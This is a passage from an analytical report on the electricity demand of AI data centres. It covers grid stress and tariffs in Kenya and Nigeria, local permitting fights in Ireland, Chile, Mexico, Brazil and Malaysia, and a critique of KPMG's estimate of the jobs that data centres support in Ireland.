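New wind farms reduce emissions when they replace fossil fuel, but a wind farm of any size built to supply a new data centre leaves the existing gas plants running as before. Daly and Logue (2025), in a submission for the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment, contrast this with electric heating and transport, whose growth displaces other fossil fuels, as when a heat pump replaces a boiler. Supporters of data centres can answer that a site refused in Ireland will open in another country and cause emissions there, but this is a good reply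 only if that country's grid is at least as dirty as Ireland's.

The Irish rule also leaves a timing gap, because it compares generation with consumption over a whole year. If a 100 MW data centre's wind farms produced 160 MW for half the year and nothing for the other half, they would meet the 80% target but supply only half of the electricity the data centre used. Gas turbines would probably supply most of the rest, because batteries run down after a few hours without wind.

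## Places where households already lack reliable power

In Ireland or Malaysia, households pay for grid stress mainly through their bills. In Kenya and Nigeria, many households have no electricity and the rest lose it regularly, so a large new load can leave people without power. They are also the best-documented cases of companies planning AI data centres in such conditions.

About 76% of Kenyans have an electricity connection, according to the business magazine *Global Finance*. In the second half of 2025, the average customer lost power 3.5 times a month, for 8.4 hours in all, according to the *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) from EPRA, Kenya's energy regulator. EPRA's target is 1.5 hours.

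### The Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, about 100 km north-west of Nairobi. Olkaria's geothermal plants use underground steam and can run day and night. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*, the first phase was to draw 100 MW and open in 2026, and the companies hoped to reach 1 GW later. Microsoft adds about 1 GW of capacity worldwide every three months.

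The developers had not broken ground on Microsoft's data centre in Kenya by May 2026, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it the company's most stalled African project. Kenyan officials deny that the project is dead. Philip Thigo, the technology envoy, said Ruto had never called it suspended, and John Tanui, a senior official at the information ministry, said talks were continuing.

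Ruto blames a lack of power. In November 2025 he told Kenyans in Doha that one data centre needed 1,000 MW and that "we have to shut down half the country" to run it. He also disclosed that some customers were being cut off every day between 5 and 10 p.m., according to Kimani (2026), in *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*.

"Half the country" is roughly right for the finished one-gigawatt campus. Running constantly, it would use 8,760 GWh a year, or 56% of what Kenya was generating in late 2025. One gigawatt was also 31% of the capacity on Kenya's grid and 41% of its peak demand at that time. The first phase would have been a tenth of that size, about 4% of the peak.

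Even 100 MW would have been difficult to supply in the evening. Kenyan demand peaks between 7 and 9 p.m., when solar farms produce nothing. EPRA's figures for effective capacity show what the other plants could deliver:

| Kenya's evening supply, December 2025 | MW |
|---|---|
| Geothermal | 876 |
| Hydro | 810 |
| Thermal plants, mainly burning heavy fuel oil and kerosene | 558 |
| Imports | 200 |
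| Bioenergy | 2 |
| Total without wind | 2,446 |
| Wind farms, at full output | 426 |
| Peak demand, 3 December 2025 | 2,439 |

On a windless evening, the country would have met that peak with 7 MW to spare, provided nothing broke down and the dams held enough water. Low rainfall had already reduced hydro output that year.

Kenya has some spare geothermal power late at night. In the second half of 2025, the grid operator held back 245 GWh, nearly all of it geothermal and mostly between midnight and 5 a.m. A 100 MW data centre running constantly would have used about 442 GWh over the same months, but no more than 92 GWh in those five hours. If thermal plants had supplied the other 350 GWh, their output would have risen by about 50%, and every customer's monthly fuel charge would have gone up. The night surplus also fell from 64 GWh in July to 15 GWh in December as night-time demand grew.

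Kenya is slowly adding geothermal capacity. Kamau reported in *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid* that two plants had begun supplying 70 MW after nearly a decade of delays. A rebuild has raised the capacity of Olkaria I, the country's oldest geothermal plant, from 45 to 63 MW, and Ruto is due to commission it on 7 December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya's Oldest Geothermal Plant Is Rebuilt* (2026). Together these projects add at most 133 MW, while Kenya's peak demand grew by 151 MW in one year.

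Other accounts attribute the failure to money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and that talks broke down when it could not promise as much as Microsoft wanted. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the state's investment agency, said in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) that G42 had also wanted state guarantees for the expansion to 1 GW, and that these would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" for a private investment.

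The timing suggests that money was at least as important as power. Semafor reports that Kenya's Treasury withheld its approval in 2025, and that by August, three months before Ruto spoke in Doha, both sides knew the project would miss its opening date. Ruto also has a political reason to emphasise the power shortage, since he is using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion programme of energy and other infrastructure and faces an election in 2027. But the shortage is real, and a payment guarantee would not have removed it.

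Companies have built far less in the region. An industry report put the live load of all East African data centres at 30 MW in 2025. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, is building a 44 MW site near Nairobi. G42 also signed a memorandum with a Kenyan developer, EcoCloud, for a 1 GW geothermal data centre, according to the Office of the President of Kenya's *Kenya, UAE Companies Sign MoU on Mega Data Centre*. The EcoCloud project still under discussion in May 2026 was for 60 MW.

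### Nigeria's data centres bring their own power

Nigeria's grid supplies about 4,000 to 5,000 MW on most days to more than 200 million people, according to Global Voices' *How fossil fuel dependency keeps Nigerians in darkness* (2025). That is at most 25 watts per person, enough for two or three LED bulbs. About four in ten Nigerians have no electricity at all. The regulator sorts the rest into bands by how many hours of supply they should receive each day, from at least 20 in the top band to at least four in the bottom one. Customers in the top band pay the most. Nigerians spent about $10.3 billion on off-grid power in 2023, mainly because the grid was unreliable.

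Nigeria's data centres are still small. MTN, a telecoms company, runs 4.5 MW in Lagos and Open Access Data Centres runs 1.5 MW, according to TechCabal Insights' *Can Nigeria’s data centres power Africa’s AI future?*. Kasi Cloud opened the first phase of a Lagos campus in May 2026, according to Techeconomy's *Kasi Cloud Datacenters Launches Operations, Eyes Nigeria’s $850m Cloud Market* (2026). That phase has 5.5 MW, and the company plans 100 MW, according to the Lagos newspaper BusinessDay. Nxtra is building 38 MW. TechCabal Insights estimates that Nigeria's data-centre capacity could pass 150 MW by 2027 if every project goes ahead, which would equal 3% or 4% of the power the grid delivers.

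Most of these sites run mainly on natural gas rather than grid power, with diesel in reserve, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Data Centre Boom*. Ayotunde Coker, head of Open Access Data Centres, said in WeeTracker's *Nigeria’s Billion-Dollar Data Centre Boom Confronts Chronic Power Crisis* that "you still need to have diesel backup" however good the utility is. In Kenya, a Greek company has proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa that would run entirely off the grid, according to Whitehead's *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (2026). It would burn imported liquefied natural gas, according to Wanzala's *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*.

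### Who pays when a company leaves the grid

A data centre with its own gas plant takes nothing from the grid in the evening, so it avoids the problem at Olkaria. It may still harm its neighbours, first by competing for gas. Nigeria has more than 200 trillion cubic feet of proven reserves but too few pipelines and plants to use them, according to the conference organisers African Energy Week (2026). Some of the grid's gas plants stand idle because gas does not reach them or the utility has not paid for it. If a data centre pays for a new pipeline, it need not take gas from anyone else. If it buys gas from a pipeline that is already full, a power station gets less, and households lose about as much electricity as the data centre gains.

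Data centres would outbid households for diesel. Renting one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa in May 2026, according to allAfrica. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.2 kW, and diesel power costs 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 48 cents an hour, less than 4% of the rent. Even if the price of fuel doubled, electricity would cost at most about 7% of the rent.

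People living near a data centre that makes all its own power also breathe exhaust, as people do near backup generators in Ireland, but this kind of data centre runs its engines every day.

The third cost falls on the utility and its remaining customers. At least 20 firms left Nigeria's grid between January and September 2025, according to Daily Trust's *Grid Failures* (2026). In Kenya, the capacity of companies' own power plants grew from 533 MW in 2024 to 604 MW in June 2025, according to The Standard's *Kenya firms boost own power plants as national capacity falls* (2025), and EPRA counted 630 MW by December.

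Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $50 million a year and sells 1,000 GWh, so customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. If factories buying 200 GWh leave, the remaining customers have to pay 6.25 cents. If the government freezes the price instead, the utility is $10 million short and repairs fewer lines, which gives other factories a reason to leave.

Solar panels make up just over half of Kenya's private generating capacity, and a customer who installs them can be worse for the utility than one who leaves the grid entirely. A factory with panels buys little power at noon but still needs the grid at 8 p.m., so the utility loses sales and must still have enough capacity to meet peak demand.

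If a data centre never joins the grid, the utility loses only a potential customer. Whether that matters depends on what the data centre's payments would have funded.

### The case for a large buyer

The African Energy Chamber, an industry body that promotes energy investment, thinks data centres can finance better supply for everyone. According to Crampes and Estache's summary of its view, data centres will speed up investment in power plants, share the cost of infrastructure and eventually lower prices for homes and businesses. Banks hesitate to lend for power plants in Nigeria because the utilities often cannot pay for the electricity. Long contracts with large technology companies would provide predictable income, according to African Energy Week (2026), the Chamber's conference.

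A contract with a rich company can make a power plant much cheaper to finance. Suppose a 100 MW plant costs $300 million and the developer borrows all of it for 20 years. At 15% interest, which a bank might charge when the only buyer is a weak utility, the repayments are about $48 million a year. At 8%, which a contract with a rich company might secure, they are about $31 million. If the plant runs at 90% of capacity, the difference is about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the data centre takes 60 MW and the grid takes the other 40 MW, the grid's customers save about $7 million a year.

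Households save nothing if a data centre uses all the power from its own 100 MW gas plant, or if the plant has no connection to the grid. This is a weakness in the examples that African Energy Week praises, which include a data centre with such a plant. An opinion article in BusinessDay addresses the problem better, arguing that data centres should sign contracts with renewable plants that feed the grid, and that every site that builds its own diesel plant wastes an opportunity to do so.

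Kenya's grid would gain from a customer that paid the full cost of its supply. The utility loses 22% of the electricity it buys to network faults, theft and unbilled use, but EPRA lets it charge customers for losses of only 16.5%. A site connected directly to high-voltage lines would avoid most of those losses and pay on time. The Chamber assumes that a rich company's promise to pay will help a poor country borrow, but in the Olkaria negotiations Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to promise to pay them.

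### The case for refusing

Crampes and Estache conclude that a regulator can be right to refuse a data centre even if the company has decided to build its own capacity. They think refusal is likely to be right where many households or small businesses can pay little, or where potential users have no access to electricity.

The long-run version of their model does not produce this result because it assumes that new plants cost no more than old ones and leaves out power lines. A stronger argument for refusing data centres is that good sites for power plants run out. Suppose Kenya can develop 300 MW of geothermal power at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and any more costs 10 cents. A data centre takes the cheap 300 MW and pays for it in full. When the country later needs another 300 MW for newly connected homes, it pays about $71 million a year more than if the cheaper power were still available.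 Drilling rigs, engineers and the state's borrowing capacity are scarce in the same way.

Refusing a data centre does not by itself connect any household. In the example from the section on special tariffs, a unit of electricity costs 80 to supply, so nobody would build a power plant for families who could pay only 70, with or without the data centre. But if the data centre paid 95 for each of its 15 units, the utility would earn 225 above its costs, enough to cover the shortfall of 10 per unit on 22 units for those families. So the case for refusing is weaker where a regulator can charge data centres more than the cost of supply and spend the difference on power for homes.

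Kenya's ordinary tariff for the largest electricity users would leave little to pay for connecting villages, even allowing for the lower cost of serving those users. In December 2025 the largest users, connected at 220 kV, paid 17.32 shillings per kilowatt-hour including taxes, plus a small charge for their maximum demand. Households that used no more than 30 kilowatt-hours a month, generally the poorest, paid 19.87 shillings, and those that used more than 100 paid 27.65.

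The strain on the grid also depends on the size of the data centre. Rwanda has about 406 MW of generating capacity, so one 100 MW site would need about a quarter of it. Stanislav Kazanov, an engineer at the software company Innowise, told allAfrica that African countries should build small data centres beside geothermal or solar plants. A government could approve a first phase of 10 MW and allow more only once new power plants were running. It would then earn revenue from the first phase and could still refuse further expansion.

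### What an aluminium smelter and the mines left behind

Data centres in East Africa and Nigeria are too small and too new to show which argument is right. Mines and smelters have bought large amounts of electricity from African grids for much longer.

Ghana finished the Akosombo dam in 1965 with the help of foreign loans that depended on a long contract with Valco, an American-owned aluminium smelter. As the Chamber's argument predicts, the lenders wanted a customer who was certain to pay, and Ghana could hardly have financed the dam otherwise. The reservoir displaced about 80,000 people, and for years the smelter took most of the dam's output at a very low price. Fewer than a quarter of Ghanaians had electricity when the state began a national electrification programme around 1989, compared with nearly nine in ten now.

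South Africa's state utility, Eskom, developed by supplying mines and heavy industry. By the early 1990s it had more generating capacity than it needed, yet only about a third of homes had electricity, because apartheid governments had left most Black households without it. Between 1994 and 1999 the country connected about 2.5 million homes, and Eskom paid for much of the work from its own income, a large part of which came from industry.

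In both countries, the large buyers paid for power plants that later served homes, which supports the Chamber's argument. But the homes waited more than twenty years in Ghana and about seventy in South Africa, until a government decided to build the lines. Neither history shows how quickly homes would have got power without the smelter or the mines. Still, both suggest that if a government wants a data centre to help unconnected families, the contract should include the power lines and a date for building them before the government approves the site.

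## What say local people have over a data centre

Regulators and ministers set the tariffs and connection rules that decide who pays for grid stress, and few households take part. People who live near a planned data centre have more ways to take part in decisions about the project. They can comment on a land-use plan, object during an environmental review, contest a water permit, go to court or lobby their elected politicians. Indigenous peoples also have a right to consultation in countries that have accepted it by treaty. How much residents can learn about a project's water and power use varies between these processes.

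| Stage | Information on water | Information on power |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use plan | None for a particular project, since the plan covers types of use | None for a particular project |
| Irish environmental impact report, under EU law | Quantity the site will use | Energy demand and energy used |
| Chilean environmental declaration | Source and amount, with evidence that the effect is not significant | Lines, substations and generators, as parts of the project |
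| Chilean ruling that a project needs no review | Whatever the developer describes | Whatever the developer describes |
| Water right in Chile or Mexico | Holder, volume and place | None |
| Consultation of an indigenous people | Effects on the people's land and water | Effects of lines and plants on the same land |

None of these stages requires an estimate of how the new load will affect other customers' bills. Since 2024, EU rules have required larger data centres to report their annual energy and water use, but the public sees only national totals.

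### South Dublin's ban

Irish councillors vote on a six-year county development plan, which sets how land may be used. By 2022 South Dublin had more than 30 data centres, and its councillors were worried about the electricity grid. In March they agreed to ban new data centres in the plan for 2022 to 2028. The council's chief executive and the national planning regulator recommended removing the ban, but the councillors voted it back in that June, according to The Echo's *Strong stance taken on plans for data centres*. A paper for South Dublin County Council argued that a moratorium would help Ireland meet its carbon targets by reducing energy use.

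The regulator found that the council "lacked robust planning rationale for imposing a blanket restriction", according to *South Dublin Council & Peter Burke in dispute over data center ban* (Dunn, 2022). In late July, Peter Burke, the junior minister for planning, announced that he would overrule the councillors because the ban breached national and regional policy (The Irish Times, *South Dublin County Council ordered to reverse ban on developing data centres*, 2022). Burke told the Oireachtas that a public consultation ran from 10 to 23 August. Echelon, a developer, also challenged the ban in the High Court (The Journal, 2022). Burke issued the final order on 18 November, and Newsgroup reported the outrage of Madeleine Johansson, the councillor who had proposed the ban.

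The reversal made little difference at first to companies without a grid connection, because the grid companies were offering none to new data centres. The ban would have mattered more for companies that already had a power contract but still needed planning permission. Those contracts now account for most of Dublin's reserved capacity. The council has since passed a motion to write to the climate minister about a moratorium, according to People Before Profit's *South Dublin County Council Passes Motion on Data Centre Moratorium*, but the minister does not have to act on the letter.

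### Google's project in Cerrillos

Google's plan for Cerrillos, a district on the southern edge of Santiago, went through nearly every stage. Chilean law requires environmental review for listed types of project, and data centres are not listed. The Cerrillos project needed a review because of the high-voltage power line planned between two substations. Google's local company, Dataluna, filed a declaration, the short form for projects whose developers maintain they will cause no significant harm. Projects with significant effects need a full impact study. Rest of World's *Tech giants build dozens of data centers in Chile* describes the declaration as self-assessed and puts Chile's approval rate at 94%.

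The state's Environmental Assessment Service (SEA) accepted the declaration in July 2019. Public consultation on a declaration takes place only if at least ten people or two registered organisations request it in writing, now within 30 working days (Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, 2026). The Cerrillos residents sent their request a day late and SEA rejected it, according to *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos* (García Domínguez, 2025).

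Google planned to cool its servers with up to 169 litres of groundwater a second from three wells. The state had closed the aquifer to new water rights because demand exceeded supply, but the company held four older rights and got permission to move them to the site. At full rate the wells would have pumped 14.6 million litres a day, or about 180 litres for each of the 80,000 residents of Cerrillos. A person uses roughly that much in a day, so the data centre would have used about as much water as all the district's homes, which is a lot to take from a shrinking aquifer. García Domínguez quotes a claim that it would use as much water in 24 hours as those homes use in a year, which is too high by a factor of several hundred.

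On 31 January 2020 the state's water directorate objected because it could not rule out that a 60 cm fall in the water level would be a significant effect. It wanted Google to reduce its net extraction. SEA asked for a clarification, and a week later the directorate changed its position. It reasoned that the previous owners had presumably been pumping, since they had paid no fee for leaving their water rights unused, and that Google would take no more than they had. The directorate added that it had no field data to confirm this. A regional commission approved the project on 24 February.

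A residents' group, Mosacat, worked to get a question about the data centre into a non-binding local referendum. The largest share of voters opposed the data centre. Tania Rodríguez, one of the group's founders, told TIME that the vote "marked the turning point in negotiations with the company", and Google later agreed to cool the servers with air. In June 2022, SEA ruled that the change needed no new review.

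The municipality and 13 of the 14 residents who had sued over the approval then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v. Evaluation Commission*. Claudia Fuentes Lizama continued alone. SEA argued that she had not shown the project would harm any interest of her own, and the company pointed out that she had moved to another district. The court decided the case on its merits anyway. It judged the project with its wells, because SEA's opinion on air cooling had not altered the original permit. Segundo Tribunal Ambiental's *Sentencia R 271 2020*, of 26 February 2024, annulled part of the approval. The judges found that the water directorate had contradicted itself and relied on hypothetical wording, and that SEA should have assessed the aquifer in its worst likely state, including the effects of climate change. They suspended the rest of the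 approval until SEA had repeated that part of the review.

Fuentes had also complained about air pollution, traffic and archaeological heritage, but the court annulled the approval on water grounds alone. Nobody asked the court to consider how much load the data centre would add to Santiago's grid. Associated Press' *Google to pause plans for big data center in Chile* (2024) reported that Google abandoned its application in September 2024 and announced that it would start "from scratch" on the same site. A year later Google had filed nothing, and it told El País and the Pulitzer Center's *The Backyard of AI* (2025) that any new project there would use air cooling.

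That redesign protects the aquifer but increases demand on the grid, because chillers that reject heat to dry air generally use more electricity than towers that evaporate water. For illustration, if a site with 100 MW of servers drew 115 MW on a hot afternoon with water cooling and 130 MW with air cooling, the redesign would add 15 MW of demand when other people's air conditioners were also running. That may well be a good trade in a long drought, but the people of Cerrillos agreed to it with Google, and electricity customers across the country had no say.

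### What Chile no longer reviews

Since the ruling, Chile has shortened the list of projects that need review. Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Aprueba modificación al Decreto Supremo Nº 40, de 2012* (2026), a decree published on 21 January 2026, requires review of a high-voltage line only if it is longer than 2 km. It also raises the review threshold for storing flammable substances to 1,000 tonnes. The old threshold was 80 tonnes, according to the law firm Guerrero's *Modificacion al Reglamento del SEIA* (2026).

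Data centres had been exceeding the fuel limit because of the diesel for their backup generators. Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental's *Informe Consolidado de la Evaluación Declaración de Impacto Ambiental* (2025) evaluates a data hall that the Brazilian company Ascenty planned in Quilicura, north of Santiago, with 765 tonnes of diesel. Both that amount and the 870 tonnes that García Domínguez reports for Cerrillos would now fall below the limit.

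A project at Alto Jahuel, south of Santiago, shows how the new thresholds work. Its developer, DC Terranova, asked SEA in May 2026 whether it needed a review, and in July SEA replied that it did not. Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental's *Se pronuncia sobre consulta de pertinencia de ingreso al SEIA del proyecto* (2026) sets out the reasons:

| Possible trigger | Threshold | Alto Jahuel |
|---|---|---|
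| High-voltage line | Longer than 2 km | About 250 m |
| Flammable storage | 1,000 tonnes | 990 tonnes |
| Power plant | More than 3 MW | 56 diesel generators, 95 MW in all, which SEA did not count because they are for emergencies |

The site's substation will have a capacity of 92.7 MW, more than a quarter of the data centre capacity the whole Santiago region was due to reach in 2026. It will stand on land that the metropolitan plan reserves for farming, though the agriculture and housing authorities gave favourable opinions. Because there is no review, residents have no comment period. SEA's ruling includes the electrical capacity but no figure for cooling water.

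Officials noticed how close the fuel store is to the limit and warned that the developer must submit the project for review if the store reaches 1,000 tonnes. The ruling is an opinion based on the developer's own description, not a building permit, and the environmental enforcement agency can still demand a review. The decision on the generators is also open to argument, because SEA's 2026 guide to data centres, which the law firm Carey summarised in *Dirección Ejecutiva del SEA publica criterio de evaluación*, lists backup generators above 3 MW as a possible reason for review.

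The government had a good reason for the new storage limits. *Reforma RSEIA* (2025), a presentation on the reform, explains that they match the health ministry's safety rules for dangerous substances. Fuel storage is an odd test of whether a data centre deserves scrutiny, but once a project entered the system because of its fuel tank, SEA also had to examine its water use, noise and air pollution, and residents could ask to be heard. The government removed this test without adding a more suitable one, such as a limit in megawatts or in litres of water a day.

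### Water rights without a named user

Water permits reveal less than environmental reviews do. In Cerrillos, the water directorate pointed out that it grants water rights without examining the project that will use the water. In the Mexican state of Querétaro, El País and the Pulitzer Center found that a Microsoft subsidiary had obtained a permit in October 2023 for 25 million litres a year. On the same day, the authorities granted 575 million litres to the property company that manages the industrial park next door. If a data centre in the park used some of that water, the public register would not show it. The state's development secretary told the reporters that he had no authority to ask a data centre how it cools its servers. A delegate who represents eight nearby villages, where taps can be dry for up to 15 days, did not know that the data centres needed water.

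### The Anacé and the TikTok data centre

Indigenous consent is in question at the Pecém data centre in Caucaia, Ceará. Omnia, a Brazilian operator, is building it for TikTok in the port's export zone, near where the Anacé people live. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TikTok datacentre sparks concerns over drought impacts*, the site is two kilometres from the Cauípe lagoon, and the Cauípe river runs through the whole of Anacé territory. The Anacé object to the water and electricity the project would use, and to the state's failure to consult them.

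Brazil is a party to Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, which obliges governments to consult indigenous peoples before approving measures that directly affect them. The consultation must aim at agreement, but the convention gives them no veto. Projects in Brazil normally need a licence for the concept, then one for construction and one for operation. Ceará's environment agency, Semace, licensed the data centre on the basis of a simplified environmental report, which requires much less than a full impact study.

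*Indigenous group in Brazil takes TikTok to court over planned data center* (Rest of World, 2025) reports that the Anacé filed a formal complaint in late August 2025, asking the federal authorities to suspend the licensing. In December FUNAI, the federal agency for indigenous peoples, asked Semace to suspend the construction licence because nobody had consulted the Anacé, according to *FUNAI requests suspension of TikTok data centre licence* (Folha de São Paulo, 2025). Neither step stopped the work. After signing a deal in May 2026 for 300 MW of wind power, Omnia told the magazine fDi that building was on schedule and operations would begin in 2027 (*TikTok data centre project raises concerns over data governance*).

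The complaint may still succeed, but each month of construction makes a suspension more expensive and less likely. The Anacé have used the same argument in court against Portocem, a gas-fired power plant in the port area, and asked the judges to annul its licence from the beginning. Consultation there could affect the electricity system more directly, because the project is a power plant. A successful complaint against the data centre might protect the lagoon or win compensation, but the data centre would still draw 300 MW from the national grid. At full load, that is about 2.6 TWh a year, nearly a third of what all Brazil's data centres used in 2024.

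### Kota Damansara and Johor

Malaysian residents have had their clearest success in Kota Damansara, a suburb of Petaling Jaya near Kuala Lumpur. In 2026 a developer applied to build two three-storey data centre blocks beside houses, on land that the local plan sets aside for business, services and transport. The site notice had wrong reference numbers and contact details and gave residents a week to object. The law prescribes 21 days, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. On 15 July the city council ordered the developer to correct the errors, which extended the period to 27 July. The Star's *Outcry over PJ data centre plan* (2026) reported about 290 formal objections by 21 July.

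The residents' complaints included noise, heat, traffic, round-the-clock operation and high energy consumption (w.media's *Data center application shelved in Malaysia after outcry from 500 households*). They could also cite a 2024 national guideline that requires 50 m between a data centre and the nearest homes (The Star's *PJ data centre not proceeding* (2026)). The developer withdrew on 30 July, before the council decided, so there is no ruling on whether energy use would have been a valid ground for refusal. In August, R. Ramanan, the local member of parliament, described the project as on hold, so a new application is still possible (Malaysiakini's *Ramanan* (2026)).

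In Johor, residents protested after construction had begun. Two companies, ZDATA and Japan's NTT Data, bought 43.5 hectares next to a housing estate at Gelang Patah in 2024 and were levelling a hill there by early 2025. *Johor assemblyman*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, lists neighbours' complaints about dust, flash floods, cracked walls and wild boar driven out of the cleared land. More than 50 people demonstrated in early 2026, demanding an end to the dust and compensation for any harm. Bloomberg's *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces backlash as residents protest* called it the country's first public protest against the data centre boom. *ZDATA Technologies Responds To Protests Of AI Datacentre In Johor* (Law, 2026) reported the company's public response to the pollution claims. On 12 February a state assemblyman, Pandak Ahmad, met about 50 residents and city officials, according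 to EdgeProp's *Dust concerns near Gelang Patah data centre site prompt enforcement review* (2026).

Kota Damansara had more objectors, but timing probably mattered more than numbers, because a developer loses much less by leaving before construction starts. The former opposition politician Charles Santiago makes a similar point in *Kota Damansara data centre row is a governance failure*, asking why the authorities wait for a protest before considering whether a project suits its site.

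In both places elected politicians took up the residents' case, and Santiago writes that the Kota Damansara case reached the cabinet. Johor's politicians dealt with dust and working hours, which a city council can control, but the price of electricity there depends on the federal government and the national regulator. The prime minister's plan to study higher rates for data centres is meant for the wider public, not just people living near a site. In Malaysia, only a national election covers roughly the same people as the electricity tariff.

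### The case for deciding nationally

Governments and developers have good arguments for not giving districts the final decision. A data centre serves people across the country, but its neighbours bear the noise and lorry traffic. If every district could refuse, each might do so, and the country could lose a project that would have benefited most people. The same reasoning applies to wind farms and power lines. Chile needs more lines to carry solar power from the northern desert and wind power from the south to Santiago, and they have to cross many districts that will gain little from them. A local veto would keep that cheap power from households in the capital, so requiring local consent could make grid stress worse.

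Delay is also expensive. *Indice Costo Economico Permisologia* (2026), a Chilean study, treats slow permitting as one of the country's biggest barriers to development, though it also notes that environmental approval protects people's health. Francisco Basoalto, the president of Chile's data centre association, complained in Diario Financiero's *Industria chilena de centros de datos avanza hacia la consolidación* (2025) that the national plan for the sector had not yet dealt with land-use rules, permit times or access to competitively priced energy. Companies such as Echelon in Dublin, which bought land under one set of rules, also have a fair complaint if a council changes those rules.

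Some officials see a larger national interest. Mozur, reporting for The New York Times, contrasted the activists in Cerrillos with ministers and researchers who fear that Chile will have no AI capacity of its own. Aisén Etcheverry, a former science minister, told the newspaper that a country loses when it can no longer understand or build its own machines. This is a better argument for a public research computer than for a Google data centre, which Chileans would not control merely because it was in Santiago.

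The case for national decisions is strongest if the national authority considers the national costs. In South Dublin, the minister and the planning regulator judged whether the ban fitted existing policy, while the energy regulator was responsible for the strain on the grid and had already acted. In Alto Jahuel, a national agency assessed a power line, a tank and some generators. Its rules did not require it to consider how a load of up to 92.7 MW would affect other customers, so although the agency was national, its decision did not account for the national costs.

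### Whether consent changes who pays

Local consent rarely changes who bears grid stress, because the people who give it are a tiny share of those who pay. Suppose a data centre in Cerrillos raised electricity costs across Chile by US$20 million a year. The district's 80,000 people are about 0.4% of the population, so they would pay about US$86,000 of that, or a little over a dollar each. If the company offered the district US$1 million a year for a clinic and a park, residents would have strong reason to accept, and everyone else would still pay more than US$19.9 million. If residents refused and the company built in the next district, they would pay the same increase without getting the clinic or the park.

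In the Texas modelling, a large new load raised wholesale prices by about the same amount wherever it was built, provided the grid could expand. So refusing a site helps electricity customers only if the project leaves the grid altogether or moves to a part of it with more spare capacity. Moving could help considerably in a case like Dublin's, where local network capacity is scarce.

Residents have more influence over grid stress when they oppose equipment that the data centre needs. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, plans a data centre in Huechuraba, in northern Santiago, in three phases. Existing medium-voltage lines can supply the first, but the other two depend on an electricity company to provide the extra power. El País and the Pulitzer Center traced a plan for 24 pylons along a 2.2-mile route over a hill that is the neighbourhood's only green space. Residents found the plan on SEA's website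 and connected it to the data centre, although an unknown company had filed it separately. The company withdrew the application, but a firm with links to the AWS project owns land along the route. If residents keep the pylons off the hill, they will also limit how much power the site can draw.

That line is more than 3 km long, so it would still need an environmental review under the 2026 rules, whereas Alto Jahuel's 250 m connection does not. The new threshold therefore favours developers who build next to a large substation. This can save customers the cost of new lines, but it also removes the review in which neighbours might have stopped the data centre from connecting.

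A local permit could in principle include conditions that protect other electricity customers, such as a duty to reduce demand in a shortage. But residents in these disputes bargained over water, dust and distance, and had little reason to bargain over other customers' bills. Ireland's energy regulator imposed such conditions, and campaigners who think them too weak are suing the regulator because no county council could change them.

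García Domínguez reports that in January 2024, community groups in Quilicura, where Google has run a data centre since 2015, joined academics and officials in drafting proposals for Chile's national data centre plan. They asked for cooling without water, a law requiring a full impact study for every data centre, and a public website showing each centre's monthly water and electricity use. They also wanted all data centres to supply their own energy by 2035. Unlike anything Cerrillos won from Google, this would directly reduce the load other customers have to support.

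## What host governments gain and who controls the compute

Governments accept the extra load because they expect investment, tax, jobs and some influence over AI in return. Ireland has published the most detailed estimate of these gains.

### How KPMG arrived at 876,000 jobs

KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), which Ireland's enterprise department commissioned, estimates that data centres in Ireland "enabled" €104 billion of gross value added in 2024 and 876,000 jobs, or 32% of national employment. Gross value added is the value of what businesses produce minus what they buy from other businesses to produce it.

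KPMG chose the six sectors that depend most on data centres, including computer services, finance, health and retail. The six together added €240 billion. KPMG asked companies what share of their Irish operations needs a data centre within various distances. It assumed that work needing one within 50 km depends on data centres in Ireland, and multiplied each sector's output by the share of such work. In computer services, 36% of €111 billion gives about €40 billion, the largest part of the total.

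The 50 km answers are hard to believe. More than 99% of the country's data centre capacity is in the Dublin area, so a company in Cork or Galway has almost none within 50 km, yet KPMG applied the percentages to national output. Light takes half a millisecond to travel 50 km through fibre and back, and about five milliseconds to travel to London and back. Few businesses would notice the difference, and KPMG itself thinks delay matters less for most business computing.

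The method also credits data centres with everything a dependent company produces. A bank also needs electricity, telephones and roads, and crediting each of them in the same way would add up to several times the bank's output. A columnist in The Irish Times compared the result to crediting traffic lights with every job that people drive to. The columnist also noted that Timmy Dooley, a junior energy minister, had recently spoken of "tens of thousands of jobs".

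KPMG is more careful with its figures than the politicians who quote them. It says they show "magnitude rather than precise attribution" and that its report is not a cost-benefit analysis. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke publishes report on the economic value of data centres* describes the jobs as "anchored" by data centres. The finance minister, Simon Harris, used the same figures to answer Fearon's report in parliament. RTÉ reported that he cited €14.6 billion in employment taxes and asked what his critics, who wanted to regulate data centres' electricity prices, would cut without the money. But the state would not lose all of that money if electricity prices rose, because some data centres would stay open, and some of the work that uses data centres would continue even if they all closed.

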